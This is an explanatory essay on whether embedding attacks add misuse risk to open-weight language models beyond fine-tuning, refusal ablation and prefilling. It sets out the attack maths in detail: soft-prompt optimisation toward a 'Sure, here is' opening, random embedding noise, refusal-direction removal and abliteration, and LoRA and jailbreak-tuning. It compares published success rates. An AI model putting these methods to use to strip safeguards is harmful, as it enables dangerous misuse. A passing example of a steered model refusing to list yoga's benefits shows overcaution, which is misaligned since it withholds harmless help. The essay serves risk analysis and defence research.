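# Whether embedding attacks add risk beyond fine-tuning for open-weight language models

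## What can an attacker do with a model's weights?

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Its developer will usually have trained it to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can get around that training in several ways. They can train the model further on examples that undo it (a fine-tuning attack). They can find the part of the model's internal activity that leads it to refuse and remove it (refusal ablation). They can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model specially chosen numbers in place of the ones that represent ordinary words (an embedding attack). Researchers have shown that embedding attacks work, but whether they make misuse any easier for someone who can already use the other two methods depends on what a model is made of and how much of it the attacker can reach.

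### From a question to an answer

A language model repeatedly assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. It can only do arithmetic, so the text must first be turned into numbers. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, describes how software splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. This list is the token embedding. A token is a word or part of one; *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models* (Breeden, 2026) splits "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness". The numbers can be read as coordinates, and training moves tokens with related meanings close together, so "raccoon" ends up nearer to "rabbit" than to "justice".

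According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and works with vectors of 2,880 numbers. Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Italy?" and the software splits this into seven tokens, six words and a question mark, then adds a few special tokens to mark where the message starts and stops. The model looks up each token's vector in a table with one row per vocabulary token, which gives 20,160 numbers for the seven tokens in the question. The rest of the computation uses only numbers, not text. Embedding attacks depend on the fact that this computation will run on any list of 2,880 numbers, including lists that match no token in the table.

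The vectors then pass through 36 layers. Each layer mixes into every vector some information from other vectors in the sequence (Breeden describes the core of this step as a weighted average with learned weights), so the last vector comes to represent the whole question. These intermediate vectors are the model's internal states. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and the closest match gets the highest probability. Here that might be "Rome", or "The" if the answer will be a full sentence. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

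The weights are the numbers that determine all of this. They consist of the lookup table and everything the layers multiply by. The model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights, stored in a file of about 61 gibibytes, and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

A model trained only to predict the next token refuses very little and will reproduce hate speech and dangerous information from the internet. Developers therefore add refusal training, which makes the model decline harmful requests and also works by changing next-token probabilities. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) explains that safety training often makes refusal words very likely immediately after a harmful request. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge, with no separate safeguard,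 so anyone who has the weights can change it. OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the refusals away, and that it would then have no means of adding protections or revoking access.

### The attacker's options

The simplest thing an attacker with a model's weights can do is run the model and type prompts into it. A hosted model, which outsiders can use only through a provider's service, usually has filters that screen requests and answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model themselves can trivially switch such filters off. There is also no provider to count the attacker's attempts or close their account.

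Prefilling takes barely more effort. The attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from them. Anyone running an open-weight model can do this because they control the text it continues.

An embedding attack changes the model's input after the text has been converted to vectors and before it reaches the first layer. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) add a short run of vectors after the request and optimise them until the model starts to comply. These added vectors, which need not match any real words, are called a soft prompt. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) use no optimisation. They add random noise to the request's vectors and keep trying new noise until the model gives a harmful answer.

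The attacker can also change the model's internal states between layers. Refusal ablation at run time, for example, removes from those states the direction that carries refusal. An attacker can make the same removal permanent by editing the weights, which people who share such models call abliteration. Other methods switch off individual neurons. Fine-tuning is the most general way to change the weights. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Unlike methods that only suppress refusals, fine-tuning can also add skills. OpenAI tested for this before releasing gpt-oss-120b by training its own malicious versions for biology and hacking, and judged that they still fell short of its "High" capability level.

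Finally, an attacker can download a model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort attackers into four kinds, from ordinary users who never modify weights to organisations with resources like a developer's. They argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one of them, because a professional team can strip the safeguards once and re-release the model for ordinary users to download. Safety researchers also use such models. Struppek and colleagues, for example, used a publicly available abliterated copy of Gemma 3 because they needed a model that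 would not refuse to write their prefills.

A user of a hosted model has much less to work with.

| Option | What the attacker changes | Does a hosted user have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt freely | The text of the request | In part; the provider can filter, log and cut off access |
| Prefill the answer | The first words of the reply | Only if the provider's interface allows it |
| Alter input vectors | The vectors entering the first layer | No; an ordinary interface takes text |
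| Alter internal states | The vectors between layers | No |
| Edit or retrain the weights | The model itself | No direct editing; retraining only through a fine-tuning service |
| Download an altered copy | Nothing | Not of the hosted model, though any open one is a download away |

Fine-tuning is possible on some hosted models as well as on open ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats fine-tuning through a provider's interface as a separate level of access, with GPT-5 as the example, and Tse and colleagues warn that such services can override a hosted model's guardrails. Embedding attacks, however, are available almost without exception only to people who hold the weights, and those people can also use every other option in the table.

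### Why the threat is puzzling

The early claims about embedding attacks are a little odd, because anyone able to carry one out could already fine-tune the model. Schwinn and colleagues, who introduced embedding attacks on chat models as a threat in their own right, called them "an important threat model in open-source LLMs". They cited earlier work showing that fine-tuning removes safety training, and used fine-tuning as a point of comparison. They argued that embedding attacks bypassed safety training with less compute, and more often, than fine-tuning did in tests on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

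This is a good kind of argument, but it depends on the resources an attack requires, and they compared against fine-tuning the model oneself. Many attackers would only need to download a model that someone else had fine-tuned. The claim has also since been made without a comparison to fine-tuning. In October 2026, Dubey and colleagues described perturbed embeddings as "a major security risk" after testing their method against five others. These included a soft prompt, refusal ablation and the removal of neurons, but not fine-tuning, prefilling or ready-made altered copies.

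### What "added risk" means

Here is a way to settle what an attack contributes. Pick a harm and an attacker. List the attacks that would be good enough for the purpose and find the cheapest. Now cross embedding attacks off the list and find the cheapest again. The difference is what embedding attacks add. In symbols, if $A$ is the set of adequate attacks, $E$ the embedding attacks among them, and $c(a)$ the cost of attack $a$ to this attacker, then

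$$\text{added risk} = \min_{a \in A \setminus E} c(a) \; - \; \min_{a \in A} c(a).$$

This difference can't be negative. It is zero whenever another method on the list takes no more resources than the embedding attack. If no other method on the list would work, the first term is infinite, and embedding attacks make a new misuse possible.

Whether an attack is adequate depends on what the attacker wants. Getting one answer to one question takes less than getting a cooperative assistant for a month, and giving the model a skill it never learned takes something different again. A comparison of attacks has to count expertise, time and the chance of getting caught, as well as computing. The attacker's options also change over time. On the day of a release there may be no altered copies available, but once someone uploads one, everyone else can download it instead of retraining the model themselves.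 It also matters whether the effort or expense of existing attacks was stopping anyone. Saving ten minutes on an attack that was already easy and nearly free probably won't lead more people to try it.

The idea of marginal risk comes from the debate over whether to release open models at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a Columbia University meeting, traces the recommendation to an earlier policy brief from the same circle of researchers. In the six-step method of Kapoor and colleagues, the analyst first names the threat, then assesses the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The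 analyst then presents evidence that open models increase the risk, estimates how easily new defences could cope, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven published misuse studies and found the analysis incomplete in six.

In their two worked cases, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for it. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without consent, because once someone has fine-tuned an image model, non-experts can make such images far more easily than with Photoshop.

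The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, also used the idea of marginal risk in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. In the *Background* chapter, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater for open weights than for closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology and less capable AI models, and greater than the risk that already-released weights had created. In the *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter, it advised the government against restricting the wide availability of weights at that time.

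Both works compare releasing a model with not releasing it, and neither compares different attacks on an open model. Added risk is also a difference between two cases, but the weights are public in both and only the attacker's tools differ. Kapoor and colleagues' definition permits this comparison because it allows for "other relevant reference points".

Applying their framework to attacks carries over its weaknesses. NTIA warned that marginal analysis does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe ones exist, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can compound into a large one. The problem is worse with attacks. Suppose prefilling, refusal ablation and an embedding attack all get the same harmful answer at the same cost, and nothing else does. Each adds no risk when compared with the other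 two, yet removing all three would leave the attacker with no way to get the answer. Embedding attacks could therefore add no risk to a model even if anyone could misuse it in an afternoon.

### Working, adding risk, and testing

It takes different evidence to show that an attack works, that it is dangerous, and that models should have to withstand it, though these claims are easy to confuse.

An attack works if it gets harmful answers out of a model that would otherwise refuse, but success alone is weak evidence that it adds risk. On two of the six models that Dubey and colleagues attacked, making each request up to twenty times already drew harmful answers to 97 percent of the benchmark's requests on one model and 99 percent on the other. Adding noise to the embeddings raised both figures to 100 percent, so the attack adds almost nothing on those models, even compared with ordinary prompting.

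Embedding attacks can also be used to test models. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues presented the attacks as a threat, but also proposed using them to probe how robust a model is, or whether it still contains information that developers tried to delete. The evidence that the attacks work as a testing tool does not depend on anyone misusing them.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks on several defences essentially always succeeded. A test that every defence fails can't rank them, so the researchers let the attacker adjust only some of the numbers in each vector (112 out of 3,584, in one example) and varied the share. This restriction makes it possible to compare the defences, but no real attacker would accept it.

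For most people, downloading an altered copy of a model may well be the easiest way to get a harmful answer, but a developer learns very little from that copy about why a defence failed.

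## How does each attack get past a refusal?

Refusal training makes a model very likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with words like "I cannot", so an attacker has to make some other opening more likely.

### Searching for vectors that make the model agree

Schwinn and colleagues first choose a target, a short opening in which the model agrees to the request ("Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request). They search only for vectors that make this opening likely, and the model writes the whole harmful answer itself. This works because a model that has begun to agree tends to continue that way, as Schwinn and three co-authors observed in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023).

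Let $e$ be the vectors of the request, $e_{\text{adv}}$ the soft prompt, and $\|$ the operation of joining the two end to end. Let $y_1, \dots, y_m$ be the tokens of the target opening. The attacker wants a soft prompt that makes the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(e_{\text{adv}}) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\left(y_j \mid e \,\|\, e_{\text{adv}},\; y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the $j$-th token of the opening, given the request, the soft prompt and the opening's earlier tokens. This is the cross-entropy loss, which developers also use to train language models. If the first token has a probability of 0.001, it adds about 6.9 to the loss. At 0.9, it adds about 0.1.

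The search then repeats one step:

$$e_{\text{adv}}^{t+1} = e_{\text{adv}}^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla \mathcal{L}(e_{\text{adv}}^{t})\right)$$

The superscript $t$ counts the steps. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ has one entry for each number in the soft prompt, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. The function $\mathrm{sign}$ keeps only whether an entry is positive or negative, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. So each step moves every number in the soft prompt by the same small amount, up or down, whichever should lower the loss. Schwinn and colleagues tried four forms of gradient descent and kept this one because it was the most stable. They set no limit on how far the vectors could move.

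An attacker who can only type text can't take steps like these, because no token is a small step away from "Sure". The best-known automated text attack, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), instead uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tests them, and swaps them in one at a time.

The loss above fits a soft prompt to a single request. For a universal attack, the attacker takes $N$ requests, each with its own target opening, and looks for one soft prompt that does well on average:

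$$\min_{e_{\text{uni}}} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_i(e_{\text{uni}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on request $i$. Schwinn and colleagues fitted such a soft prompt to half of a benchmark and found that it usually worked on the other half too. An attacker with a universal soft prompt does the work once and then asks whatever they like, which is much closer to having an altered model. Fitting to many requests can also give better answers. In a separate test on a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, universal soft prompts recovered more facts than individual ones. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, in which the search makes the opening very likely without making a correct answer any more likely.

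When Schwinn and colleagues tested embedding attacks for harmful answers, they had the model continue from the request, the soft prompt and the target opening, which already contained the agreeing words. The test therefore combined a soft prompt with prefilling. This may not change the results much, since a low loss means that the model would probably have written the opening by itself. But we can't tell from the success rates how much of the success was due to the soft prompt.

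### Smaller changes, and random ones

A soft prompt adds vectors to the request. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, add none and adjust the vectors of the request's own words. Their loss has a second term that penalises distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(E) + \lambda \, \lVert E - E_0 \rVert^2$$

$E_0$ holds the original vectors and $E$ the adjusted ones, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the target opening, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to distance. If the first search fails, the attack starts again from the original vectors with a longer target, for up to four rounds. Unlike Schwinn and colleagues' attack, it then has the model write its answer from the first word.

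One might expect that tampering with the vectors of a request would garble its meaning. It mostly doesn't. When Li and colleagues replaced each adjusted vector with the nearest token in the vocabulary, they got the original request back exactly, on all four models they attacked. The answers stayed on topic for the large majority of requests. They count it as an advantage that the attack leaves the visible prompt unchanged, but someone running a downloaded model has nobody to hide the prompt from. (The attack also can't be passed on as text, because the text is just the original request, which the model refuses.)

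The change to the vectors is small. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports a similar result for attacks with no distance penalty. The successful ones left both the length and the direction of the vectors almost unchanged. Evidently, a request that a model refuses and a version that it answers can lie very close together.

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, offer a theory of why this happens. Take a harmful request and consider every tiny change to its vectors. Some changes affect how the model interprets the harmful meaning, and others leave that interpretation alone. Let $g$ be the change that most increases the model's tendency to answer, and let $P_U g$ be the part of $g$ that alters the harmful meaning. What remains is

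$$r_{\text{escape}} = g - P_U\, g$$

If this is not zero, an attacker can push the model towards answering while it still understands the request. Chen and colleagues call such a change a refusal-escape direction. They prove that, under certain conditions, no setting of the weights can completely remove these directions while keeping the behaviour the developer wants on harmless requests. The proof does not rule out making the directions too weak to matter.

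Chen and colleagues started with text attacks that had already worked, using five methods on five models. They lined up each successful prompt with the refused original and moved in a straight line from the original's vectors to the successful prompt's. Many of the answers turned harmful within the first 5 percent of the path, at points that correspond to no text. But the two prompts usually differ in length, so the researchers had to pad them with vectors of zeros. Another of their experiments found that padding alone exposes escape directions, so it may account for some of the early switches to harmful answers.

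If points that yield an answer are this close to a refused request, even an unaimed change might sometimes land on one. Dubey and colleagues rely on something like this. They feed the model

$$E(x) + Z, \qquad Z_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $E(x)$ holds the vectors of the request $x$ and every entry of $Z$ is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. They add the noise once, to the request, and don't add any to the words that the model goes on to generate. The method has no target opening and no gradient. A given draw may produce another refusal, a harmful answer, a reply in a different language or plain nonsense, which is why they keep redrawing. Asking many times can't account for all of the success, because on the models that refuse most reliably, the same number of attempts without noise rarely worked.

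### Retraining the weights

A fine-tuning attack uses nearly the same loss. The attacker collects $N$ harmful requests $x_i$ with compliant answers $y_i$, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the answers likely:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,j} \mid x_i,\; y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,j-1}\right)$$

Apart from the averaging, fine-tuning differs from the embedding attack in two ways. The gradient changes the weights instead of the input, and the targets are normally whole answers instead of just their openings. So the attacker needs examples of the behaviour they want, which an embedding attack doesn't require.

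In LoRA, the small added matrices $B$ and $A$ multiply to give a correction to an original weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, then $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$, where the rank $r$ is small, such as 8. (Implementations also multiply $BA$ by a constant.) The product $BA$ has the same dimensions as $W$, but the attacker trains only $B$ and $A$, which are much smaller.

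Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 conversations for comparison. That seems too few to teach a model the subject matter of a whole benchmark of harmful requests, but they probably don't have to. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models already learned a great deal of harmful knowledge from their original training text, so attackers often fine-tune only to remove the refusals. The examples then only have to train the model to answer such requests, and each one reinforces that same behavior.

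There is decent evidence that attacks can draw out harmful knowledge a model already has. Kuo and colleagues got harmful answers from models using prefilling and refusal ablation, neither of which teaches a model anything. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the examples are harmless. Harmless examples contain no dangerous knowledge, so the knowledge in the later answers must have been there before. If the model never learned a subject, fine-tuning it on a hundred examples of compliance will make it answer questions on that subject, but the answers will be wrong.

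### Subtracting the refusal direction

Refusal ablation needs neither a target answer nor, in its standard form, a gradient. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and recorded its internal states just after each instruction. At a given layer, they averaged the states for each set and took the difference:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{q \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(q) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{q \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(q)$$

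Here $x(q)$ is the model's internal state on instruction $q$, and $r$ is the vector from the average state on harmless instructions to the average state on harmful ones. A candidate for $r$ was computed for every layer and several token positions. The final $r$ is the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, with little effect on anything else.

To remove the direction, scale $r$ to length one, write the result as $\hat{r}$, and replace every internal state $x$ with

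$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top} x$$

The product $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ measures how far $x$ points along $\hat{r}$, and the formula subtracts that much of $\hat{r}$ from $x$. For example, if $x$ had two numbers instead of thousands, with $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, then $x' = (0, 4)$. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token position. An attacker can get an identical result through abliteration, which applies $W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$ to each weight matrix that writes into the internal states, so that the model can never produce the direction.

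Removing the direction worked on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Adding it caused refusals instead. When asked to list the health benefits of yoga, one model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because removal stops refusals and addition starts them, the direction must help cause refusal. It also seems to be related to the words of a refusal. *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (2025) found that "cannot" was among the closest matches to the refusal direction in the output vocabulary of a small Llama 3.2 model. Still, Arditi and colleagues warn that the name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does, and that the vector might represent something like harm or danger.

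The "single direction" of their title now looks too simple. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for directions instead of averaging internal states. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations

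$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

of $n$ vectors at right angles to one another, leaving out the zero vector. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the worst directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions.

Five vectors at right angles needn't be five separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that removing one direction can weaken another in later layers, even when the two start at right angles. They then searched for directions that don't affect each other at any layer, and found several. On a small Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of these together worked better than removing the standard direction. This is good evidence of several mechanisms, though the researchers optimised every direction for the same target responses.

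*Recoverable but Unused* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using Leetspeak, in which writers replace letters with digits that look like them. On a Llama 3.2 model, removing the direction calibrated on ordinary English reversed between 22 and 30 percent of refusals in English but at most 2 percent in Leetspeak. In a separate test on the same model, the direction for Arabic reversed 51 percent of English refusals, so a direction can work on text unlike the text it was calibrated on. The model therefore seems to refuse Leetspeak requests partly through another mechanism.

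### Comparing the sizes

The attacks differ greatly in how many numbers the attacker has to choose. Take the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which works with vectors of 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers. A LoRA attacker might train corrections to two matrices in each layer, the query and value matrices, which take part in mixing information between tokens. The query matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096, and the value matrix turns 4,096 into 1,024. At rank 8, the thin matrices for one layer hold

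$$8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) + 8 \times (4{,}096 + 1{,}024) = 65{,}536 + 40{,}960 = 106{,}496$$

numbers.

| What the attacker chooses | Arithmetic | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One refusal direction | 1 × 4,096 | 4,096 |
| A soft prompt of 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
| A rank-8 LoRA on query and value matrices | 32 × 106,496 | 3,407,872 |

At two bytes per number, the refusal direction would take up roughly 8 kilobytes, the soft prompt 164 kilobytes and the LoRA 6.8 megabytes. Even the LoRA amounts to only about 0.04 percent of the model's weights. All three are small enough to email, so the differences in size hardly matter to an attacker who wants to share their work with others who have the model.

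An attack's size limits how much new information it can carry, which matters if the attacker wants to teach the model something. But size is a poor predictor of how well an attack removes refusals. The refusal direction is the smallest of the three and works on many models. In the Harry Potter test, Schwinn and colleagues recovered more answers with a single universal vector (30.9 percent) than with 20 (25.5 percent). *PrisonBreak* (2024) gets past refusals by flipping at most 25 bits in a model's weights, fewer than it takes to store two of the numbers in the table, although the attacker has to find the right 25 among billions.

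The count also depends on how one describes the attack. A refusal direction is 4,096 numbers, but the attacker applies it at every layer and to every token. Writing it permanently into this Llama model means editing the token table and two matrices in each layer, about 2.9 billion weights. Finding even a small attack such as a soft prompt takes considerable computing, because each step of the search requires a forward and a backward pass through the entire model.

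### Do the attacks work on the same mechanism?

If all three attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction, a defence that protects that direction might stop them all, and an embedding attack would be an indirect form of ablation. If they work differently, a model that resists one could still be vulnerable to another.

The evidence of a shared mechanism is fairly strong for text attacks. Arditi and colleagues found a string of characters that made a small Qwen model comply with harmful instructions. In a test limited to this one string and model, they measured how strongly the refusal direction showed up in the model's internal states. Adding the string to harmful instructions reduced the direction to about its level for harmless ones, while a random string of the same length had no such effect. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention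 from the instruction to the string.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) tested four kinds of text attack on three models. All four pushed the models' internal states against the refusal direction, far more than chance would explain. The researchers then reran the successful attacks while holding the direction at its normal level for harmful requests, and the attacks largely stopped working. This second test is more convincing because it shows that the attacks depend on suppressing the direction.

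No published experiment seems to have run either test on an embedding attack, so the evidence is indirect. Any string of text is also a sequence of input vectors, so if some strings suppress the refusal direction, some soft prompts must do so too. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) optimised strings to reduce the refusal direction directly, and found that reducing it at all layers and positions worked better than reducing it in one place. But this only shows that a soft prompt could work that way. The loss that Schwinn and colleagues minimise rewards an agreeing opening regardless of how the model produces it, and a search over tens of thousands of numbers has many ways to produce one.

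Other attacks get past refusals in different ways. *HARC* (2026) separates a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing. One of its text attacks suppressed only the refusal direction, another only the harm direction, and a third both. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied prefilling on four models and found that their internal representation of harm stayed intact while they complied. This bears closely on embedding attacks because a soft prompt is optimised to make the model produce much the same words that a prefill supplies directly.

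Changing the weights can also get past a refusal without suppressing the refusal direction. In *PrisonBreak*, the direction was almost as strong after the bit flips as in the original model, but the model still answered. Because *PrisonBreak* flipped bits rather than fine-tuning the model, its result doesn't show what a typical LoRA does to the direction.

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from research on defences. Yu and colleagues measured how often refusal ablation still drew harmful answers from models that had been given different kinds of extra safety training. One kind trained the models to withstand optimised changes to their token embeddings, and another trained them to refuse even with the refusal direction removed.

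| Harmful answers under refusal ablation (%) | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Extra refusal training only | 50.8 | 70.0 | 44.2 |
| Trained against embedding changes | 36.5 | 67.2 | 64.4 |
| Trained against refusal ablation | 10.4 | 21.1 | 18.8 |

Training a model against embedding attacks does not protect it nearly as well against ablation. Compared with ordinary refusal training, it gave better protection against ablation on Llama, made little difference on Mistral and did worse on Gemma. This is only limited evidence that the two attacks work differently, because such training normally uses small changes to the input, while ablation removes a direction at every layer.

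Yu and colleagues also did not run embedding attacks on the models that had learned to withstand ablation. Until someone does, a developer who has protected the refusal direction has no good reason to assume that embedding attacks will fail.

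## Which attack succeeds most often?

Two groups of researchers have compared fine-tuning and embedding attacks on ordinary models, which have refusal training but no special defence, and they got opposite results. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues found that an embedding attack did slightly better than fine-tuning on Llama 2. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Kowal and colleagues tested many more models and found that fine-tuning did better on the larger ones. Each group put more work into the attack that did better in its tests, and the two groups counted successes differently.

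### A close result on Llama 2

Schwinn and colleagues took their requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They fitted a universal soft prompt to half of the requests and tested it on the other half. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights less precisely. After 50 training steps, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 88.8 percent of the test requests. The soft prompt matched that rate after 9 steps and reached 91.6 percent after 20.

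The test half had about a hundred requests, so a lead of 2.8 points is a difference of about three answers, which is close to a tie.

The fine-tuning figure also comes from training on one sample of 100 conversations for one length of time, and the researchers reported no attempts with other data or settings. They put more effort into their own attack, comparing several forms of gradient descent before choosing one. An attacker whose first attempt at fine-tuning got 88.8 percent could easily try again with more examples, so that figure is better read as a minimum for what fine-tuning can do to Llama 2.

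The fine-tuning result, 88.8 percent after 50 steps, is also odd because it is identical in an earlier preprint of the paper that used a different test. In that preprint, Schwinn and colleagues used AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests. They fitted the soft prompt to 130 requests, tested it on the other 390, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase such as "Sorry". The soft prompt took 30 steps to match fine-tuning and reached 93.6 percent after 90. The later version changed the requests, the split and the way of judging answers, and the soft prompt's results changed accordingly.

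A new test could give the same decimal by chance, but it seems more likely that they reused the old figure. Even in the preprint, no whole number of successes out of 390 rounds to 88.8 percent (346 gives 88.7 and 347 gives 89.0), but 462 out of the full 520 does. The fine-tuned model may therefore have been tested on a different set of requests from the soft prompt all along. This makes a lead of three answers hard to rely on, though it doesn't show that fine-tuning was better.

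### Forty trials against one

Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on each of 21 open-weight models with up to about 8 billion weights. Sixteen were ordinary models, and five were versions of one Llama 3 model that other researchers had hardened against attack. Six of the attacks fine-tuned the model on harmful examples: full fine-tuning, LoRA, training on examples in French, and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning. In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker adds the same phrase or framing to every training request, so the model learns to comply when it appears. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless text from books, to see how much damage a well-meaning user might do by accident. The ninth attack was a soft prompt.

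The researchers ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, using a search program to vary settings such as the length of training. They measured capability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects, with up to ten options per question. They threw out any trial in which the model lost more than 10 percent of its original exam score, and kept the most harmful of the rest.

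They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score. A judge (here GPT-4o-mini) decides whether the model refused, then rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and how convincing. If $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $s$ and $c$ are the two ratings, the score is

$$(1 - r) \times \frac{(s - 1) + (c - 1)}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0, and an answer rated 5 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores 0.875. The ordinary instruction-trained Llama 3 8B refused an average of 10 percent of the time across the malicious attacks, and its ratings averaged 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. With those averages, the formula gives $0.9 \times (4.82 + 4.75 - 2) / 8 \approx 0.85$, which matches the average score that Hossain and colleagues report for the model.

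| Fine-tuning attack | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with an "educational" framing | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a trigger phrase | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning on French examples | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a style instruction | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning with the educational framing was the strongest of the nine attacks on 14 of the 21 models. On every ordinary model with 7 to 8 billion weights, the best attack scored between 0.86 and 0.90. The embedding attack raised harmfulness on models of that size by what Hossain and colleagues call a "comparatively mild" amount.

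*TamperBench* tested the embedding attack at only one fixed setting, which earlier work had found effective, because each run took too long to repeat 40 times. The fine-tuning scores are also slightly inflated, since the researchers chose the best of the 40 fine-tuning trials using the same score they then reported. *TamperBench* therefore has the opposite imbalance to the Llama 2 comparison. It is good evidence of what a determined attacker can get from fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence of what the same attacker could get from a soft prompt.

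The evidence about fine-tuning matters more for judging added risk. If fine-tuning already scores 0.86 or higher on an ordinary model of this size, a perfect embedding attack could raise the score by at most 0.14. Embedding attacks could therefore enable very little new misuse of such models, though they could still add risk by requiring fewer resources than fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also works on larger models. In a smaller set of trials, Hossain and colleagues used LoRA with only 64 harmful examples and reached 0.86 on a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and 0.93 on Llama 3 70B. They did not try a soft prompt on either model. Schwinn and colleagues attacked Llama 3 70B with soft prompts and report a success rate of 100 percent. We can't say which attack did better, because Schwinn and colleagues report the percentage of answers that were harmful, while Hossain and colleagues report an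 average score for the quality of harmful answers.

Even two versions of the same score can give different results. When Hossain and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small model trained to imitate its scores, the average score for the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B under malicious attack fell from 0.85 to 0.76. That drop is about as large as the gap between the best and worst fine-tuning attacks in the table.

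### One attack, six success rates

Several research groups have tested soft prompts on Llama models. Their results range from complete success to success on about one request in six.

| Tested by | Model | Requests | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
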